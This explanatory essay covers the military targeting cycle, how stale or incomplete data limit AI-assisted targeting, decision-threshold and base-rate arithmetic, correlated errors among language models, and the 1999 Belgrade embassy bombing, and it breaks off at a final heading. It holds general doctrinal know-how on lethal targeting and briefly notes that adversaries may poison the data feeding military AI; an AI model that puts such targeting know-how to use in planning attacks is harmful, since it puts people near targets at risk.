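# Human judgement in the targeting cycle and how data quality limits automated targeting

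## How a military target is chosen, checked and struck

Targeting is the process of selecting targets, ranking them and matching a weapon or other response to each one. Large armed forces do this in stages, known as the targeting cycle, and software now does much of the sorting, ranking and recognition. According to *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, the US Department of Defense announced in late February 2024 that it had used artificial intelligence to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, made it urgent to ask what a person must do in targeting that a computer cannot, and what happens when the data are wrong.

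The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* sets out the US version of the cycle for operations in which several services fight under one commander. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has the same six phases under nearly the same names. The details below come from the 2018 edition of the US doctrine. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced that edition, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the six phases.

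In US usage, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for action. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, cites an example from the Pentagon's manual in which a terrorist network is the adversary and a front company that ships weapons for it would be a target. A building becomes a target because of what people do in it, and it can stop being one when that use changes, even if the building itself does not.

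### One building through six phases

In a hypothetical case, a drone has filmed lorries arriving by night at a two-storey warehouse on the edge of a port town, and an informant reports that the lorries carry rocket motors.

Phase one starts before anyone has looked at the warehouse. The joint force commander receives direction from the president and the secretary of defense and turns it into objectives, priorities and rules for identifying targets. In NATO, the governing council also approves the broad sets of targets that commanders may consider. In this example, the objective is to stop rocket fire on a harbour, and the commander ranks the rocket supply chain above barracks and airfields. Software can help forecast what the enemy will do next. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests using game-theory models and decision trees. But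 the commander still has to choose the objective, and even the narrower job of comparing candidate plans requires judgement. In its student guide, the Joint Targeting School (2017) calls that comparison "a subjective process" and warns staffs not to turn it into an equation.

In phase two, target development and prioritisation, analysts begin with the system the warehouse belongs to (factory, depots, roads, launch sites) and ask how much each part matters and how quickly the enemy could repair or move it. Then they open an electronic folder on the building itself. Much of the content comes from the target database, which in the US is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Each entry holds an identification number, a name, a code for the building's function, coordinates and a written description. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) allow only the organisation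 responsible for a record in the validated part of the database to change it, so an analyst elsewhere who spots a mistake has to file a change request and wait for the owner to act on it.

Recognition software is useful at this point. Project Maven, a US military programme, automatically detects objects in drone imagery and video. Software of this kind could find the lorries in many hours of footage, but it could not determine from the footage alone whether the crates held rocket motors or flour.

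A target folder goes through two checks before the target is added to a list. The first, vetting, tests whether the intelligence is accurate. Under the 2016 standards, the commander's staff send the folder to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Each agency votes to concur, to concur with comments, not to concur, or to abstain because it lacks the expertise or information to judge. The agencies normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or 48 hours if the request is urgent. They vote only on whether the place performs the function listed in the database. The second check covers any concerns about the consequences of attacking it.

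The standards illustrate this with a sample file on an invented shipping company. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The imagery agency also concurs, and the file completes vetting, even though the agency comments that the label "Unidentified Area" on a graphic nearly four years old should read "Recreation Area" and that the folder has no statement on collateral damage.

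In validation, operations staff and lawyers check whether striking the target would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, decides. The warehouse could pass vetting and still fail validation if the agencies agreed that it held rocket motors but the commander's guidance ruled out strikes in the town. More worrying, a validation board can reason carefully about law and objectives and still approve a strike on a warehouse that the enemy emptied last spring.

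The US Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require vetting. In 2016 they wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated", but let commanders skip it at their own risk. Their 2018 doctrine called it optional and intended it for targets that the commander considers easy to mistake or that may have both military and civilian uses, saying that vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. The concern about capacity is fair, but somebody has to notice that a target is risky before the extra check begins, and an outdated entry for an ordinary depot may not look risky. Even when a target is vetted, an adverse vote does not bind the commander. NATO has dropped the word "vetting" from its doctrine because it regards vetting as a national responsibility. Its intelligence staff carry out "quality control" instead, and its definition of validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of sources.

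Once validated, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list records places that forces may not attack, including hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites, and staff must keep it up to date. A listed place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. A clinic missing from the list still has whatever protection the law gives it, but a computer searching the list will not find it. The services nominate the validated targets they want to strike, and the commander approves a single ranked list.

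Phase three, capabilities analysis, suits computers best. Specialists enter the building's size, shape and hardness, and the height and angle of the attack, into models of weapon effects, which calculate how many weapons are needed for a chosen probability of damage. Trained staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the unintended harm to people and property nearby. For a building, the 2016 standards require them to identify the nearest civilian object within a set radius and give its distance and direction. If there are flats sixty metres from the warehouse, planners might choose a smaller bomb or a different hour. The estimate helps the commander apply the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that nobody may decide such a strike "solely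 through a mechanistic or numeric process", and they refer cases above a set threshold of concern to the secretary of defense or the president.

In phase four the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and planners assign aircraft, munitions and sensors to the targets. Optimisation software can propose these assignments and count the sorties each option would use, but someone has to decide whether a warehouse under surveillance is worth more left standing as a source of intelligence than destroyed. Staff condense the long target folders into briefs, so the commander learns of a doubt an analyst raised in phase two only if somebody keeps it in the brief.

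Phase five covers mission planning and the strike. Staff check again that the target still contributes to the objectives and that they have located it correctly, and they seek positive identification. NATO describes this as reasonable certainty that an entity is a valid military objective and divides it into function and location. Location is easier to confirm. Software can match live video of a warehouse to a reference image, but the building's function is harder to establish from the air because the roof looks much the same whether it covers rocket motors or flour.

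Phase six is combat assessment. Analysts use video, imagery and mission reports to estimate the physical damage, the loss of function, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and they recommend whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. Analysts also check the measures of success that staff chose in phase one, such as whether the rocket fire on the harbour has fallen. If it has not, the enemy may have had a second depot, or the record of the first may have been wrong, and the analysts need to find out which before they nominate the next building.

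### Planned targets and targets that appear

The warehouse is an example of deliberate targeting, in which a force plans strikes on targets from a list. Some of these targets have a fixed time of attack. Others are "on call", meaning that planners have prepared the attack and are waiting to locate the target.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. If a lorry with a rocket launcher drives out of the warehouse gate, US forces handle it through a faster sequence inside phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They detect the lorry, establish what and where it is, and follow it. In the "target" step they validate it as a target, check the no-strike list and other restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Then they fire and make an initial assessment of the result. Planned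 targets pass through the same steps, mostly to confirm decisions that staff have already made.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in dynamic targeting as in deliberate targeting, but accept less detail. A target is ready when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. The risk from bad data differs between the two kinds of targeting. Analysts have time to check the records used in deliberate targeting, but those records become outdated. Dynamic targeting relies on sensor images that are minutes old but may show very little of what a person or vehicle was doing an hour earlier.

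US Army brigades and divisions use a shorter method called decide, detect, deliver, assess. Crifasi, in the Modern War Institute article, assigns software to each step: forecasting to decide, pattern recognition to detect, weapon-target pairing to deliver and image interpretation to assess. The scheme builds on a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that examined eight AI methods. Some other methods were unsuitable. Random forests and generative adversarial networks gave no explanation for their targeting solutions, which Crifasi regards as a legal obstacle because commanders are accountable for the result, and naïve Bayes methods treated speed, altitude and heading as unrelated.

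Crifasi also hopes that automation could eliminate human error from vetting. It could plausibly prevent a mistyped coordinate, but it is hard to see how it would help with a record that was already wrong when the software read it. Crifasi still calls for doctrine to specify the points at which a human must intervene.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

All the software in the warehouse example is decision support. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to strike to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A recognition program that draws a box around the lorry on an analyst's screen is decision support, but the same program would be part of an autonomous weapon if it steered a drone into the lorry without further human approval.

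People often describe the difference by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting:

- With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the system attacks without approval and nobody is in a position to intervene.

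Writers use the labels loosely. Crifasi wants commanders to remain "the final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop, though a person who must approve each strike would be in the loop on the definitions above. US policy avoids this problem by referring instead to human judgment over the use of force. A larger problem is that the labels describe a person's position but not what the person knows. An officer who approves the warehouse strike is in the loop whether they spent a week with the folder or ten seconds looking at a map symbol. The extra time may not help if the folder and the symbol both rely on the same wrong database entry.

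### What makes data good enough

Data quality means how well the data suit the decision at hand, and it has four parts.

An accurate record gives the building's true location and a function code that matches what the building does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected some mistakes. In their 2016 standards, they mark database coordinates "for reference only", tell analysts to derive new ones if the recorded point is more than a nautical mile from the centre of the facility, and give instructions for a place that has two identification numbers.

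Currency means that the data are still true. A stale record was once correct but no longer matches the place it describes. A warehouse, for example, can change hands in a week. Under the same standards, each command sets a cut-off date for the intelligence behind its targets, and a target that passes the date should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. Target graphics for deliberate planning need a fresh check only every five years, unless another rule or an operational need requires one sooner. In a crisis, staff must recheck the relevant graphics before operations begin.

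Data are complete if they include everything that bears on the decision. The entry for a warehouse may be accurate and up to date but still omit a clinic next door. Such gaps are hard to catch because a map with no clinic on it looks the same whether an analyst searched the street and found none or nobody searched.

Data are representative when the examples behind a model or an estimate resemble the case it is applied to. A recognition program trained on pictures of desert depots may do badly on a port in the rain, even if every picture was recent and correctly labelled. Crifasi notes that advanced neural networks need very large labelled datasets, which forces often lack in tactical settings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly warn that an estimate from the older models of weapon effects may hold under one set of conditions but not under another, and that relatively minor variations can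 upset it.

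## The argument that machine prediction needs good data and human judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that the more an armed force relies on AI, including to find and rank targets, the more its people matter. Avi Goldfarb is a professor of marketing who works on the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay is a scholar of international affairs. They start from the observation that when one good becomes cheap, the goods people use with it become more valuable.

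### Four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Military writers call the same cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Goldfarb and Lindsay credit Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1959 that a real decision involves values, facts and inferences from the two. In the warehouse example, the data are the drone footage, the informant's report and the database entry. The prediction is an estimate of how likely the crates are to hold rocket motors. Judgement means deciding how much destroying the motors would be worth and how bad it would be to bomb a flour store. The action is to strike or hold fire.

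Prediction in this sense means filling in missing information about the present or the future, so a program that labels a roof in a photograph is predicting. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) illustrates judgement with the example of a weather forecast. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying an umbrella.

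Machine learning has made prediction better, faster and cheaper. Just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter, cheaper prediction should make data and human judgement more valuable, because prediction depends on data and needs judgement to give it a purpose.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, put the idea into a formal model. A decision-maker picks the action x that maximises

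∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here θ is the true state of the world, s is a signal about it, F(θ | s) gives the probabilities of the possible states given s, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from action x in state θ. Prediction supplies s. In standard models u is known, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody has to spend time and effort working it out for each possible state. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The choice is easy if the bank is certain whether the payment is fraudulent. Otherwise the bank also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and by paying a thief, and a fraud score contains neither figure.

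The model supports the argument about war less firmly than it might appear to. Agrawal and colleagues show that prediction and judgement reinforce each other as long as judgement is not too difficult, but Goldfarb and Lindsay regard judgement in war as notoriously difficult. The model also assumes that only people can judge.

An army may also decide not to supply more human judgement even when that judgement becomes more valuable. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If one officer had reviewed each target for twenty minutes, the reviews would have taken about 333 hours, which is the work of fourteen officers for the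 full 24 hours.

### Why war is short of both

Companies that succeed with AI usually have many similar past cases to learn from and a clear measure of success. Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that war complicates all of them. Large sets of past examples are scarce because each war has unique features. Feedback is unclear because goals are ambiguous and shift. Machine learning also needs stable patterns, but both sides keep changing their weapons and tactics. War most easily meets the condition that errors be tolerable, since most commanders accept some mistakes, including civilian casualties, as part of fighting. This tolerance makes automation easier to adopt, but it does not reduce the danger to people living near a target.

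Commanders struggle to obtain accurate data even on their own forces, according to *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report adds that data on human behaviour are particularly hard to use because much of that behaviour cannot be observed directly. The same problem affects data on a building's function, which depends largely on what people do there.

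Clear judgement is scarce because services, allies and political factions disagree about the aims of a war and about which targets are legitimate. A coalition may never agree on the value of an emptied rocket depot, whereas a company can settle on profit as its measure of success.

Enemies will also attack both the data and the judgement. In an earlier Brookings Institution essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) expect adversaries to poison data, spread disinformation, adopt tactics absent from the software's training examples and present more morally fraught targets. The force that owns the warehouse could corrupt the prediction by parking empty lorries outside a flour store every night. It could also move families into the depot, which might leave the prediction accurate but would make the commander's judgement much harder.

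### Which tasks suit automation

The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by how much good data they have and how clearly people can define the judgement in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

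The mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks, which follow predictable routes with abundant data, are a civilian example of the top-left box. In a statement from Georgia Tech, Lindsay says that armed forces should look at "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs". His 2023 article adds recruitment, medicine, civil affairs, intelligence analysis and operations research. Much of this work follows set procedures and uses standard forms, which produce the consistent records that software needs.

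Targeting errors belong in the top-right box because the goal can be clear (hit military objects, spare everything else) while the data are poor. Other tasks in the targeting cycle belong elsewhere in the table. Calculating how many bombs will collapse a roof of known thickness belongs near the top left, and choosing the campaign's objective belongs at the bottom right. The right box for establishing what happens under the roof depends on how much is known about the place. The US military has used AI outside the safest box. In the war on Iran, it used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

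### Rare targets and false flags

Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. A classifier finds 90 per cent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 90 military buildings and 495 civilian ones, so about 15 per cent of its 585 flags are right.

The classifier still labels about 95 per cent of all the buildings correctly, so its maker could advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, even though a program that never flagged any building would be 99 per cent accurate.

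The share of flags that are correct depends on the proportion of buildings that are military (π), the proportion of those that the software finds (s), and the proportion of civilian buildings that it wrongly flags (f).

Share of flags that are right = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

| Military buildings in 10,000 | Civilian buildings wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
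| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The first and last rows describe the same software. The share of correct flags is much higher in the last row because military buildings are ten times as common there, as they might be around a large base. If a force tests a classifier near such a base and then uses it across an ordinary town, most of the flags will be wrong, even if the error rates are the same as in the test. The error rate can also change. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of civilian buildings in a desert trial but 1 per cent in a rainy port, the share of correct flags falls from 90 to 48 per cent.

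Somebody also has to choose how readily the software flags a building. Suppose a stricter setting finds 60 of the 100 military buildings and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the others, or about 50. More than half the flags would then be right, but the software would miss 40 military buildings instead of 10. Engineers who choose between the two settings are judging whether 30 more missed military buildings are worse than about 445 more false flags, although the choice may look like a technical adjustment.

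### Records that go out of date

Suppose that a target database lists 3,000 military sites, all of them correct on the day analysts entered them, and that 1 per cent change use each year. The chance that a site still has the same use after ten years is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90.4 per cent, so about 287 of the 3,000 sites will have changed. The record for the school in Minab was out of date in this way.

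No algorithm that reads only the old entries can identify those 287 sites. If the entries carry dates, software can estimate that a ten-year-old entry has roughly a one in ten chance of being out of date. If warehouses have changed hands more often than airfields in the past, it can put warehouses at the top of the list for reinspection. But whether a particular warehouse has changed depends on events after the date of its entry, so finding out requires a new observation. Inspecting every site every five years and correcting the entries would keep the number of outdated entries below about 147.

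Stale records are easy to overlook because the database as a whole seems reliable. Any commander would be cautious about the classifier, since only 15 per cent of its flags were right. But people tend to trust a list that is 90 per cent right, even though analysts cannot tell from the list which entries are wrong.

### How sure is sure enough

Let holding fire count as zero. Striking a building that really is military brings a benefit B, including whatever harm the strike prevents, and striking one that is not has a cost C. If the probability that the building is military is p, the expected value of striking is

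pB − (1 − p)C

This is greater than zero only when

p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken strike is as bad as a correct strike is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 99 per cent.

Software can estimate p from data, but people have to set B and C. The value of destroying a depot depends on the aims of the war, and the seriousness of a mistake depends on how much weight the attacker gives to the lives of the people inside. The legal rule of proportionality also requires a value judgement. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow purely numeric decisions about civilian harm, so the formula cannot replace a commander's decision, but it does show which parts of that decision a sensor can help with.

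A commander who ordered a strike based on one of the classifier's flags, which has a 15 per cent chance of being right, would be making an unstated judgement that the harm of a mistaken strike is less than a fifth of the benefit of a correct one.

The values of B and C also determine how recent the data must be. Suppose every site that changes use becomes civilian. If C is nineteen times B, the threshold is 95 per cent, and an entry that was correct when analysts made it stays above that threshold for five years and drops below it in the sixth. If C is only nine times B, the threshold is lower and the same entry stays above it for ten years. How long intelligence remains usable therefore depends partly on how bad the force thinks a mistake would be.

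Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds that divide patients into those whom a doctor should leave untreated, test further or treat at once. A publication of the US National Academies explains that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In its example, the probability of disease is 98 per cent after an abnormal exercise test and 76 per cent after a normal one. With a treatment threshold of 50 per cent, the doctor would treat the patient either way, so the test is useless. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the doctor would treat only after an abnormal result. In targeting, a commander who gives great weight to avoiding mistakes therefore has more reason to order another drone flight over the warehouse.

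### When a school and a barracks look the same

A school and a barracks could both appear in a database as a two-storey concrete block with a walled yard and heavy traffic at eight in the morning. If every field in the two records matches, any rule that reads only the records will treat the buildings alike, even with a bigger model or a faster computer. If the rule includes an element of chance, both buildings will have the same probability of being struck.

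Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tested what people can add in such cases, using records from a hospital emergency department. They sorted 2,893 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract into 669 groups, each made up of patients with identical values for the nine inputs to a standard risk score. Within the groups, they compared physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with what later happened. The decisions carried information about risk that the nine inputs did not. Most groups held only a handful of patients, so the researchers treat this comparison as suggestive. They also compared patients with the same overall score and found that physicians could tell many higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

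The physicians had an obvious advantage because they could examine the patient. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes the general case, in which the algorithm receives the data X while the expert sees both X and other information, U. The paper proposes testing whether experts add anything that no algorithm could draw from X. If they do not, an organisation might consider automating the prediction or limiting people's power to override it.

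The problem can also arise when records differ. Alur and colleagues call a group of cases indistinguishable if, within the group, the output of every model that an organisation could feasibly use is almost unrelated to the true outcome. The school and the barracks may have roofs of different colours, but the difference does not help to identify them if roof colour is unrelated to function.

A human reviewer who sees only the target folder faces the same limit, because they have the same information as the software. If the folder contains a false statement and nothing that casts doubt on it, careful reading will not reveal the mistake. The reviewer can still notice when the software has misread the folder, for example by overlooking a comment in Arabic. But to correct an error in the underlying facts, the reviewer needs new information, such as a recent photograph, a phone call to someone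 who knows the street, or a memory of driving past the playground.

Without such information, a person may do worse than the machine. Alur and colleagues note that researchers have known since at least 1954 that simple statistical rules often predict better than experts. In their own study, the risk scores were highly competitive with the physicians. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) also finds that algorithms often do better on average, but that people can improve the predictions in particular cases that an organisation can identify beforehand. This favours sending reviewers to the cases where they are likely to know something extra over having them glance at every case.

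### Why a second check may add nothing

Armed forces often respond to the risk of error by adding another check. Suppose that two reviewers examine the 287 changed sites, and each has an 80 per cent chance of spotting that a site has changed. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a site 4 per cent of the time, and only eleven or twelve changed sites will get through. But the chance that both are wrong is

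P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

If both reviewers read the same old entry and have no other evidence, the second will almost certainly repeat the first one's mistake. The files for all 287 sites could then show two approvals.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved a general version of this. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if each juror is more likely than not to be right and their votes are independent, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the jury grows. Dietrich and List instead assumed that all the jurors see the same evidence and that their votes are independent only once that evidence is fixed. As the jury grows, the majority settles on the best reading of the evidence, but the chance that this reading is true can never exceed the chance that the evidence is not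 misleading.

In the database example, that ceiling is 90.4 per cent. Suppose each reviewer interprets an entry correctly 95 per cent of the time. One reviewer would then be right about 86.4 per cent of the 3,000 sites, including the few cases in which misreading a stale entry happens to give the right answer. A majority of three would be right about 89.9 per cent. Adding more reviewers would not raise the figure above 90.4 per cent, but an inspector who visited the sites could exceed it.

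The four agencies that vet US targets can protect against errors if each consults its own sources. An intercepted conversation and a new photograph may both be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If all four agencies rely on the target folder, or on reports that trace back to one informant, their agreement is little better evidence than one agency's judgement.

A second AI model is not an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5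 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not reliably identify it. These figures come from legal questions rather than satellite images, so they do not carry over to targeting, but they show that an organisation has to measure the independence of its models before relying on it.

Reviewers also see only the targets that the software flags, so careful review cannot make up for what it leaves out. In the district of 10,000 buildings, an officer who checks all 585 flags will still miss the ten military buildings among the 9,415 that the classifier did not flag. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander is aware that anyone has made a choice.

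### Better sensors and models

The most common objection to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that technology will overcome the limits they describe, and much of this is right. Cutting the rate of false flags from 5 to 0.1 per cent would make 90 per cent of the classifier's flags correct, and newer models may achieve that. Better sensors can also keep records up to date. If satellites photographed all 3,000 sites every week, and the pictures revealed every change of use, fewer than one site on average would change between photographs.

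Software can also look for new information. It could compare the database with recent maps, search for a school's web page, or request another image when the sources disagree. The identical-record limit requires fresh evidence, but that evidence need not come from people. Software that finds some may do more to prevent a mistaken strike than an officer who rereads the folder. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore a stronger case for checking facts against an independent source than for having people do the checking.

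Some of the gap will remain, because a building's function will still be hard to establish from the air and an enemy who knows that a sensor is overhead can stage the movements it records. According to CSET, questions such as what the enemy will do next are irreducibly uncertain. The advocacy group ARI says in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that current models are most dangerously fragile in the conditions that make autonomous weapons most useful, such as lost communications. The objection holds for errors that new data can reveal, provided that somebody has arranged to collect the data, but not when the software only gets better at analysing old data.

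### People and bad data

A valid objection to this argument is that bad data misleads people too. In 2014, as Islamic State fighters advanced on the Iraqi city of Mosul, US Central Command believed that Iraqi forces would repel them. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, explain that the Iraqi figures included "ghost soldiers", who gave up half their pay in return for not turning up. Solly and Tarshish argue that AI could not have prevented the disaster because an algorithm would have relied on the same inflated numbers, but human commanders had relied on them as well.

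Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that people can doubt a reported number of soldiers and go and count them. That is a good reason to value people who have the time, contacts and authority to investigate, but it does not apply to an officer who has ninety seconds and only the same data as the software.

### Values written in advance

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that software can also apply values that people have set beforehand. If people can specify in advance what to do in each situation, one judgement can govern many cases. For example, a programmer could enter a threshold of 95 per cent and a list of forbidden targets, and the software would apply them the same way at any hour, whereas tired officers might not.

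This changes when people exercise judgement and who exercises it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of automation to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation, because the commander's instructions go straight to the machines. A mistake in those instructions then spreads widely. If the commander sets the threshold too low, the software will apply it to every building on the list.

Values can also go out of date, as records do. A commander might reasonably set a threshold of 90 per cent for depots in an empty industrial district. If displaced families move there, a mistake would do more harm, so the threshold should rise. Software can raise it automatically if the programmers foresaw the change and a sensor can detect it. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on US missile defence, doubted that anyone could foresee enough. Lindsay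 recalls his argument that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons and targets, and that the enemy could overturn some of those assumptions on the day of battle.

An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the broader criticism that automated targeting relies on a model of war "premised on being entirely calculable". Putting numbers on B and C can make a moral disagreement look settled when one group has only entered its own answer. Leaving the values unstated does not avoid this danger, because every strike on uncertain evidence implies some view of how bad a mistake would be. Writing down the threshold at least lets critics challenge it.

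A more ambitious version of the objection is that software could choose the values itself. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI had no way, outside simple closed settings, to work out what people value. That argument is weaker now that a language model can produce a plausible ranking of outcomes on request. A program trained on past strike approvals might also predict quite accurately which threshold a commander would choose. But its predictions would rest on earlier decisions, including the bad ones, and accurately predicting what a commander would accept does not show that the commander ought to accept it. Writing values into software beforehand therefore works for narrow, repetitive cases where people have agreed on the answer and conditions stay much the same. Someone with the authority to do so still has to set the values and change them when the situation changes.

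## The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. NATO was more than six weeks into an air campaign meant to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying. US officials told China that 20 people were injured, but *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for the US Congress, gives the number as 27.

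Most of what is known about the cause comes from two US government accounts. *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* is the text of an explanation that the diplomat Thomas Pickering gave in Beijing in June 1999. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) is CIA director George Tenet's testimony to a committee of Congress that July. According to both, the bombs hit the building they were aimed at, which the Americans had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms procurement office.

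People drew lines on a map, entered coordinates and read folders, and machine learning played no part. On the US account, the procurement office was a legitimate target, and the error was in the locations of the office and the embassy rather than in anyone's value judgement. Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that nobody had authority to attack an embassy and everybody knew it.

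### From a street address to coordinates

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which the CIA began to consider in March 1999. The agency usually advised on which kinds of target mattered and left the military to prepare the target folders. This was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign, according to Dumbaugh.

The CIA had an address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington looked for the building on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of the three maps marked it. The officer then tried a land navigation technique that the US military teaches for estimating the position of distant objects.

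According to the State Department, the officer marked three buildings with known addresses on the 1997 map: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from the buildings to that street and assumed that each line would meet it at the same house number as the building. On this assumption, a line from a hotel at number 10 would meet Bulevar Umetnosti at number 10.

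That works only if parallel streets follow the same numbering sequence, have odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the sequence when a street changes its name. Some of these assumptions were false. The estimated location was that of the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real directorate.

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the officer's estimate was a prediction. Tenet said that the technique gives only an approximate location and should not be used for aerial targeting. But the estimate entered the target folder as a set of coordinates with no warning attached and, in the words of both US accounts, "took on the mantle of fact".

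### The embassy's old address

China had moved its embassy from Old Belgrade to New Belgrade in 1996. The 1997 US map still placed it in the old town and showed an unidentified building at the new site. The 1996 commercial map did not mark the embassy, and the 1989 map predated the move. Every US military and intelligence database that listed the embassy gave its former address, about four miles from the new site.

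The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list, and US officials had visited the building several times. The CIA later found a 1997 report that gave the correct address, but nobody had copied the address into a database because the report was mainly about something else.

Tenet attributed the neglect to the databases' purpose, which was to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid. People saw keeping them current as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated" work, and managers often cut it first when money was short. Tenet also thought critics made too much of the 1997 map, since any city map is out of date the day after it is published. That is fair of maps in general, but if this one had labelled the building correctly, the officer would have stopped before anyone consulted a database.

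Staff checked for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the mistaken coordinates and found none. The list of places not to hit could not correct the target database because both contained the embassy's old address and, as the State Department acknowledged, the two had not been built independently.

Tenet argued that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. It probably would have, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. A no-strike list identifies protected buildings but cannot confirm that a building is the intended target. If the officer's lines had met at an ordinary office block, even a perfect list would not have included it, and the bombs would have fallen on whoever worked there.

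### Why the reviews confirmed the mistake

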